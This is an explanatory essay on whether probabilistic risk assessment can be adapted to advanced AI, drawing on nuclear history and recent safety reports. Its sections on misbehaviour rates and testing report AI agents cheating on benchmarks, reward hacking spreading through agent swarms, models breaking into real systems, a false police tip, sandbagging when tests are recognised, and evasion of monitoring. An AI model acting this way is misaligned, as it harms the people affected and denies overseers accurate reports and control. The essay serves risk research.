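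How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on the test. Earlier audits of hacking benchmarks had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all runs and 3.4 percent of successful ones, far below Kouremetis's 37 percent of successful runs. He also found that strict instructions not to cheat reduced cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent of runs, but four models cheated more after a warning. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives two very different rates. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. In a test where Anthropic's staff had written the start of the model's response, the model took destructive actions 18 to 25 percent of the time. The two rates cover different behaviour in different circumstances, so an analyst has to decide which is closer to the accident in question.

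Real incidents are rarer but more informative about what can go wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them access. One uploaded malware to a public code library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

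Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's July review covered about 141,000 transcripts, which makes the rate for the same four incidents about 1 in 35,000. Counting only tests that were connected to the internet by mistake would give a much higher rate still. An event tree requires that last rate and an estimate of how often someone makes that mistake.

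The incidents also had a common cause. One faulty setup removed the barrier between the models and the internet in several tests, and Anthropic had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking to measure their abilities. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The models stuck to the exercise, didn't hide what they had done and in some cases tried to stop. But when the company edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked.

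In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further cases, in which Claude had acted on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. It had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident. That delay may be the most useful number for an accident scenario, because it measures how long a barrier took to respond.

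### From misbehaviour to a large accident

A misbehaviour rate covers only the first step of an accident scenario. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and cheat in 0.8 percent of them, which comes to 80,000 cheats a day, or 29 million a year. If a year passes without a disaster, the chance that a given cheat causes one is probably below about 1 in 10 million. But with another 29 million cheats the next year, that limit still allows up to three disasters. If agents had cheated a thousand times as often, the limit per cheat would be a thousand times lower, and the result for the year would be the same. To get a lower yearly limit, analysts would need to measure the later steps too, such as how often reviewers miss a harmful change and how often engineers fail to reverse it.

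Records of harm are a poor substitute, since they usually omit the cases in which nothing happened. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from users. A language model rated 41 percent of them as negligible and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. People rarely report that their AI behaved well, and they probably report a larger share of deleted databases than of small annoyances. Analysts can use the collection to find scenarios, but not to calculate how often agents cause severe harm.

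Rates for single agents can also mislead when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In large networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Suppose a company has one agent do a task and three others check it, and the scenario requires all four to cheat. If each cheats independently 2 percent of the time, the chance is about 1 in 6 million. If the first cheats 2 percent of the time and each of the others then follows 44 percent of the time, the chance is about 1 in 600. Rejecting the first cheat may not stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, 34 percent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

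It is also uncertain whether an agent that cheats on small tasks would cheat when much more is at stake. The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) states one view. An agent that ignores a small restriction may well ignore a large one, and Claude Mythos 5's attack on a target that looked real is some evidence for that. But companies supervise dangerous work more closely, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Researchers can study this by raising the apparent stakes in steps and measuring how the rate of cheating changes, though they can't safely test the largest accidents this way.

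## Whether the methods transfer to advanced AI

When Rasmussen's team estimated how often the core of a large commercial reactor would melt, nobody had seen that happen, but engineers had seen many pumps and valves fail. Many objections to simulating AI accidents rest on the claim that AI has no comparable parts with a record of failures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling as a central practice in established high-risk industries but still "nascent" for the most advanced AI. Critics doubt that risk modelling for AI can mature, though some of their objections are much stronger than others.

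### No parts list

Engineers can assess a power grid by listing its generators, transformers and breakers and combining their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues, who want to adapt PRA to AI, concede that nobody can take a modern AI model apart in this way. Training produces billions or trillions of numbers, with what the model has learned spread across them, so a fault tree cannot divide the model into smaller parts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, write that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

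The analysis can stop at the model as a whole if analysts can measure how often it does the wrong thing. Nuclear analysts already treat reactor operators this way, without a detailed account of how an operator works. Much of the system around a model can still be broken into parts, such as document filters, permissions, human reviewers and the switches that disconnect an overloaded power line. An event tree for an electricity company's AI agent is fairly similar to one for a control room.

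The 1975 study's error rates for operators are also a reason for caution, because they were badly wrong when a whole crew trusted the same gauge. An engineer who understands a pump's parts can predict how it will behave at an untested pressure, but a failure rate for a whole AI model applies only to conditions like those in which it was measured. Analysts can therefore say much more about an AI system doing a particular job than about a model by itself.

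Dependence between steps is a harder problem. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that five uncertain quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and that each pair may be correlated. Most current models of AI risk leave out these correlations, even though an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

If the quantities are related mainly because they all depend on the AI's general ability, the analyst can add that ability as a common cause and estimate ten links to it instead of 45 correlations. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it, can represent this. These networks also grow quickly, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities unless the analyst simplifies it.

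### No physical limit on the harm

A reactor can't release more radioactive material than its core contains, so even WASH-740's worst case had an upper limit. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, draw a similar contrast between AI and asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate an asteroid's energy to how often one like it arrives and how much damage it does, so they can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. Nobody has comparable equations for the unknowns in AI, which concern technological progress and how people govern AI.

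Physics limits reactor accidents less than this suggests. It limits how much radioactive material can escape but not the harm, which for a fire in Fukushima's fuel pool would have depended heavily on the wind. People can also limit what an AI system can do. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the systems around it are, which resources it can reach and what it is allowed to do. If a purchasing agent can spend at most $10,000 a day and an accountant checks its orders every week, it can waste at most $70,000 between checks.

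But that spending limit is itself a barrier that can fail. Nobody can give a reactor ten times its stock of iodine by mistake, but a set-up error gave Anthropic's models internet access they were not supposed to have. Analysts therefore have to include the limit's failure among their scenarios, and once it fails there may be no useful upper bound on the loss.

### Attackers and models that learn

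Touzet and colleagues use phishing to show why repeated attempts, unlike repeated coin tosses, are not independent. An attacker whose first 100 emails fail learns from them before writing the next. If the first email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through and that chance never changes, 100 emails give the attacker about a 10 percent chance of at least one success. If every failure instead multiplies the next email's chance by 1.05, the chance of at least one success rises to about 93 percent.

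AI systems can cause a similar problem without any attacker. Models sometimes satisfy the wording of a goal or rule while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while it runs.

Security analysts have long dealt with adaptive opponents by modelling their choices or by hiring people to stage attacks. Sometimes analysts don't need to predict those choices. In the earlier example of a site with two entrances, an owner who assumes that every intruder will use the weaker one estimates that 15 percent will succeed, and the true rate can't be higher however the intruders divide themselves between the entrances. An AI company can likewise assume that every attempt will go through the weakest route on its list.

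This upper limit holds only if the list is complete. The site's owner can walk around the building looking for a third entrance, but a company that gives an AI agent access to thousands of programs can't check them all. A capable agent may find a route that the testers missed. An incomplete list of scenarios is therefore more dangerous when the system can adapt than when it fails at random.

### Tests that a model can recognise

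Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. During one test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that the questions might be a test of its alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues also describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

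Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.1 percent, and analysts who know the 90 percent figure can correct for it. If it recognises every test, the measured rate will be zero, and no correction can recover the true rate.

Evaluators are trying to design tests that catch this behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that early efforts have reduced it without eliminating it, and that penalising it in training can instead teach a model to evade monitoring. Companies can also measure misbehaviour in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. This works for frequent, minor failures, but measuring the rate of catastrophic ones this way would mean letting them happen.

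A model can also pass tests and fail in use without recognising that it is being tested. Researchers who trained language models to sound warmer found that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice. The models' scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. This is a more familiar engineering problem, and testing the system under the conditions of actual use should catch much of it.

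### Models that change during the study

According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of time AI agents can work on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continues, it will grow about sixfold during an 18-month study. The NRC could spend more than a decade studying the Vogtle site because the two reactors were still recognisably the same at the end.

Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally preferred updating a risk model whenever the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result would each be a reason to review the model. To make this practical, analysts would record the assumptions behind every number. A new AI model might change three inputs to the blackout scenario, but not how much fuel the hospitals store. Participants still worried that too few people work on risk models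 to keep up.

An incident record can correct an estimate over time, but only if the system stays the same for long enough. Suppose analysts think it equally likely that an agent causes a serious incident in one month out of 10 or in one month out of 1,000. After a year without an incident, they should put the chance of the higher rate at about 22 percent. If the developer replaces the agent every six months and the old record is no guide to the new agent, that chance never falls below about 35 percent. Successive models share a lot, so the old record is still useful, but analysts have to judge how much weight to give it.

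To estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks, analysts also need to know how often attacks succeed without it. Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to measure as more attackers use AI in ways that victims can't see. Researchers may have to recreate it in experiments with volunteers who work without AI.

### More uses than anyone can list

The same AI model may write software for a bank, answer patients' questions and help a student with homework. Touzet and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to define a complete and stable set of accidents for such a system. Experts at the workshop suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Even in cybersecurity, which has detailed catalogues of attack methods, analysts cover only some of the possibilities, and there is no comparable catalogue for loss of control.

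Reactors also have far too many accident scenarios to list. But most of the serious ones involve damage to the core, so analysts can start from that event and work backward. AI has no single event of this kind. Analysts can still work backward from a particular harm, such as a regional blackout, because a blackout has far fewer possible causes than a language model has uses, and grid operators already know many of those causes. This approach will miss harms that nobody thought to start from and harms that build up from many small failures in different places.

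A lower bound is enough for some decisions. If three scenarios already justify the cost of a safeguard, adding the missing scenarios will usually strengthen the case. But a company can't use a lower bound to show that its system is safe enough.

### Forecasts without a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticise estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster has only three ways to justify such an estimate to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events (a reference class), as an insurer does with drivers, but no past event is similar enough. The second is to calculate from a theory, as scientists do with asteroids. Without either, the forecaster is left with the third, personal judgment, and these judgments vary enormously. The table shows estimates from a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people skilled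 at predicting events such as political crises, spent months trying to persuade each other.

| Chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of the participants changed their minds. The forecasts were based mostly on informal speculation about what a superintelligent AI might do, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to trust this speculation more than anyone else's.

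The pseudonymous writer titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Extrapolating from those deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe current AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show whose estimate to trust. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is identical except for never going below 1 percent, and calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably by their scores. That figure applies if the forecasters predict different events. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event also had a true chance below 1 percent. Overestimating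 rare events is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But they are still right that a good track record doesn't settle whose estimate to trust, because someone who is good at predicting rare storms or bankruptcies may be bad at predicting AI catastrophes.

Published estimates of the risk from advanced AI may be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and a common scoring rule puts no limit on the penalty for forecasters who call something impossible if it then happens. Both effects are plausible, but neither shows how large the error is, so an unreliable estimate of 3 percent is not evidence that the true chance is close to zero.

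Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong against any single figure for extinction, and nearly as strong against the estimate of a 12.8 percent chance of losing control by 2070. It is much weaker against estimates for the early steps of a cyberattack. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that break-ins are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, and that the chain of events in each can be traced. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using forecasts of extinction in public policy, and accept that such forecasts may help companies with private decisions.

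### Saying how much is ignorance

Lohn proposes reporting ignorance separately from probability. He imagines that someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, and he calls this minimum the Belief in a star. Up to four sides might have one, so the Plausibility is four in six. A single probability, such as one in three, would not show the gap between Belief and Plausibility.

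The same gap could underlie the estimates for AI. One study found that a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 percent, about 250 times a sceptical group's figure. Someone who says 25 percent might have strong evidence on both sides, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe, or almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent. A government would have good reason to fund research in the second case and less reason in the first.

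But a range from 0.1 to 99.7 percent is too wide to settle whether to release a model. Officials would still have to choose, and their choice would imply some view of how likely the harm is. Lohn's method is better for finding out what forecasters disagree about than for deciding.

### Decisions that don't need a precise probability

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion accident. On average, it is worth buying if the chance without it is above 0.2 percent. Someone who believes the chance is 0.4 percent and someone who believes it is 12 percent disagree by a factor of 30, but both should buy it. If their estimates were 0.01 and 0.4 percent, only the higher one would justify buying it, so they would have to settle the disagreement first. Analysts can calculate the threshold first to find out whether their disagreement about the probability affects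 the decision.

Defenders of AI risk modelling often point out, correctly, that early nuclear analysts had no meltdowns to count either, but those analysts did have records of failed pumps and valves. For loss of control, AI analysts are closer to the Brookhaven scientists in 1957, who couldn't calculate a probability at all. For cyberattacks, they are somewhere between these two groups.

Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes hidden assumptions, missing evidence and steps at which many attacks could be stopped. The Lewis group gave similar advice about reactors. If analysts also write down their reasons, as Wisakanto and colleagues require, a reviewer can find the step people disagree about, even if nobody can show who is right.

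Analysts may also agree on how to rank safeguards even when they disagree about much else. For example, two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage, but both show that safeguard A prevents more of it than safeguard B. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models built on different assumptions, as weather and climate scientists do.

Weather forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, because they find out every day which ones were right. Researchers can't weight models of AI catastrophes this way, because they have no comparable record of outcomes. Several models may also agree only because the people who built them read the same papers. As a partial check, researchers could test single steps in a model, for example by measuring how much an AI helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's assumption.

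Workshop participants doubted that fine detail was worth adding to a model where the evidence is poor, because every extra step needs another guess and the result can look more precise than it is.

### Combining estimates with guarantees

Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to combine probabilities with fixed requirements, as the five industries they studied do. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. AI developers would estimate most risks, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Developers would have to prove that the most severe harms cannot happen.

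They admit that nobody can provide such proofs for current AI. Nobody can specify in advance everything a model might do, a model may find a way around a rule that seems to have no loopholes, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

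Touzet and colleagues expect guarantees to become necessary at about the point when models can hide their abilities in tests, which would also make the estimates less reliable. They call for urgent research into AI designs that can be proved safe and into ways of understanding how existing models work, but neither helps a company that wants to release a model next month.

They also demand more than the industries they cite do, arguing that the probability of the worst harms must be zero. A reactor that passes its deterministic tests can still melt down, because those tests show only that it can survive certain accidents under certain assumptions. At Fukushima, those assumptions included a maximum tsunami height, which the 2011 tsunami exceeded.

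Companies could apply that more modest kind of test now to the equipment around the model. They could assume that the model does the worst thing its permissions allow and check whether the harm stays within a limit. The electricity company's agent would pass if ordinary automatic switches that don't respond to its commands kept any overload from spreading. Engineers can test those switches without understanding the agent.

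This test works best for systems with narrow permissions. An agent that can write and run code across a whole company would probably fail it. A chatbot with no permissions might also fail, because it could persuade a person to do something dangerous. The company would then have to restrict the system or rely on estimates instead. The test could still prevent some accidents without requiring a new kind of AI.

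### Safety engineering for a particular use

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that established safety engineering starts with a system's stated purpose and a limit on how much risk from it society has decided to accept. Engineers then check the system against that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and are mainly concerned with military uses. In their view, AI companies talk about safety without settling either the purpose or the limit, and have borrowed terms such as "safety case" while weakening their meaning. They call this "safety revisionism".

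Specifying what an AI system will be used for answers several of the objections to modelling it. An analyst who knows that a model will sort medical scans in one hospital can list the likely failures, measure their rates on similar scans and limit the harm by having a doctor check the results. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the idea that an AI is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A doctor who knows what mistakes colleagues tend to make may therefore miss the software's errors.

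This approach covers less of the danger from a model that anyone can use, because criminals don't follow the model's stated purpose. Bengio and colleagues also note that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault could appear in all of them at once. A thousand hospitals could each carry out a good assessment and still miss the risk that their software will all fail on the same day. Somebody also has to assess the shared model, and the methods that Touzet and colleagues propose are more useful for that.

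Both groups want public institutions, not AI companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West take this principle from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, which he compared with the risks of everyday life. The NRC later chose a goal for early deaths that is 200 times stricter, and no calculation could have shown which limit was right.

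Khlaaf and Myers West are too generous to the nuclear industry when they describe its risk limits as the product of broad democratic deliberation. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it regulated, and it chose not to publish its alarming update of WASH-740. An AI regulator that copied these early practices would not satisfy Starr's principle.

### The nuclear analogy

Critics often say that AI is too different from nuclear technology for comparisons to help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works acknowledge many differences. AI is mostly software, which is harder to detect than uranium. It has far more uses than nuclear technology, and private companies lead its development. No event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced wide agreement about AI's dangers.

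Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology is still valuable, because many uses of the comparison don't require the two to be alike. Some authors borrow concepts such as deterrence, and others use nuclear history to argue that governments can at least consider radical proposals. Failures can be instructive too. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Other countries may reject a proposal to control AI for the same reason if it locks in one country's lead.

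Hatz's sample favours this conclusion, since she included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Someone who found the analogy useless would probably not have written such a work. Most of the works also concern weapons, treaties and international rivalry. A smaller, newer group covers the regulation of nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic about building on existing methods. One proposal in that group would require AI developers to show, as reactor owners do, that their risks are below a set limit before they proceed.

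The case for accident simulation depends less on the analogy between AI and nuclear technology than the debate suggests. Chemical companies and banks adapted the method even though they have nothing like a reactor core. They needed a way to describe how an accident unfolds and some evidence about its steps. Khlaaf and Myers West reject comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons but treat nuclear safety engineering as a model. These positions are compatible because a field can adopt a way of checking safety without facing the danger it was developed for.

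### The current expert view

Bengio and colleagues list PRA among many methods for assessing AI risks, including audits, safety cases and STPA, and don't single it out as the best. They find little evidence about how well any current risk management practice works in reality. They report that experts disagree about loss of control. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

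They do agree on a structure for the problem. An AI system would need the ability to escape control, a tendency to use that ability and a setting that gives it the opportunity. These conditions form a small fault tree in which all three must hold. Researchers have some evidence about each one separately, mostly from laboratory tests, but little about how they would combine. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat models and of uncertainty estimates among the gaps in the evidence. So although they doubt current methods, they still call for more of the work that accident simulation involves.

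Governments face what some researchers call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. Scenario analysis can help a little by identifying measures that would be useful in many different accidents. Faster incident reporting is one, since it would help whether the cause was a criminal, a faulty update or an AI evading its safeguards.

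### False assurance and inflated fear

A risk estimate can make a dangerous technology look respectable. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that AI companies will use the language of safety engineering to suggest that their products meet established standards when they don't. Something similar happened in the nuclear industry, where Rasmussen's study had a reassuring summary that the NRC later disowned.

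Narayanan and Kapoor worry that speculation about extinction gains authority when someone attaches a percentage to it. Governments might then restrict openly available AI models, harming many people, because of a number that nobody can justify. Touzet and colleagues warn that people judge an event more likely when an example comes easily to mind, so experts may give a much-discussed scenario a higher probability than a less vivid one with better evidence.

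The same report can leave readers either too frightened or too relaxed. WASH-740 left out probabilities, but readers could still dwell on its worst case or on the mild one in which the containment held. Refusing to quantify AI risks is therefore unlikely to prevent either reaction.

Who does the calculation, and whether anyone can challenge it, matters more. AI developers know most about their models, but they also profit from low estimates. Jackson and colleagues report support for having developers build a first risk model and independent evaluators challenge it. They also report a warning that auditors shouldn't sell other services to the companies they audit. Publishing everything could help attackers, so the workshop's participants favoured releasing the general findings and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. That is a reasonable compromise, though outsiders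 would have to trust a check they couldn't repeat.

The calculation can stop a release only if the company chooses its limit before seeing the estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that limits fixed in advance will probably need simpler models, whose results another team can reproduce.
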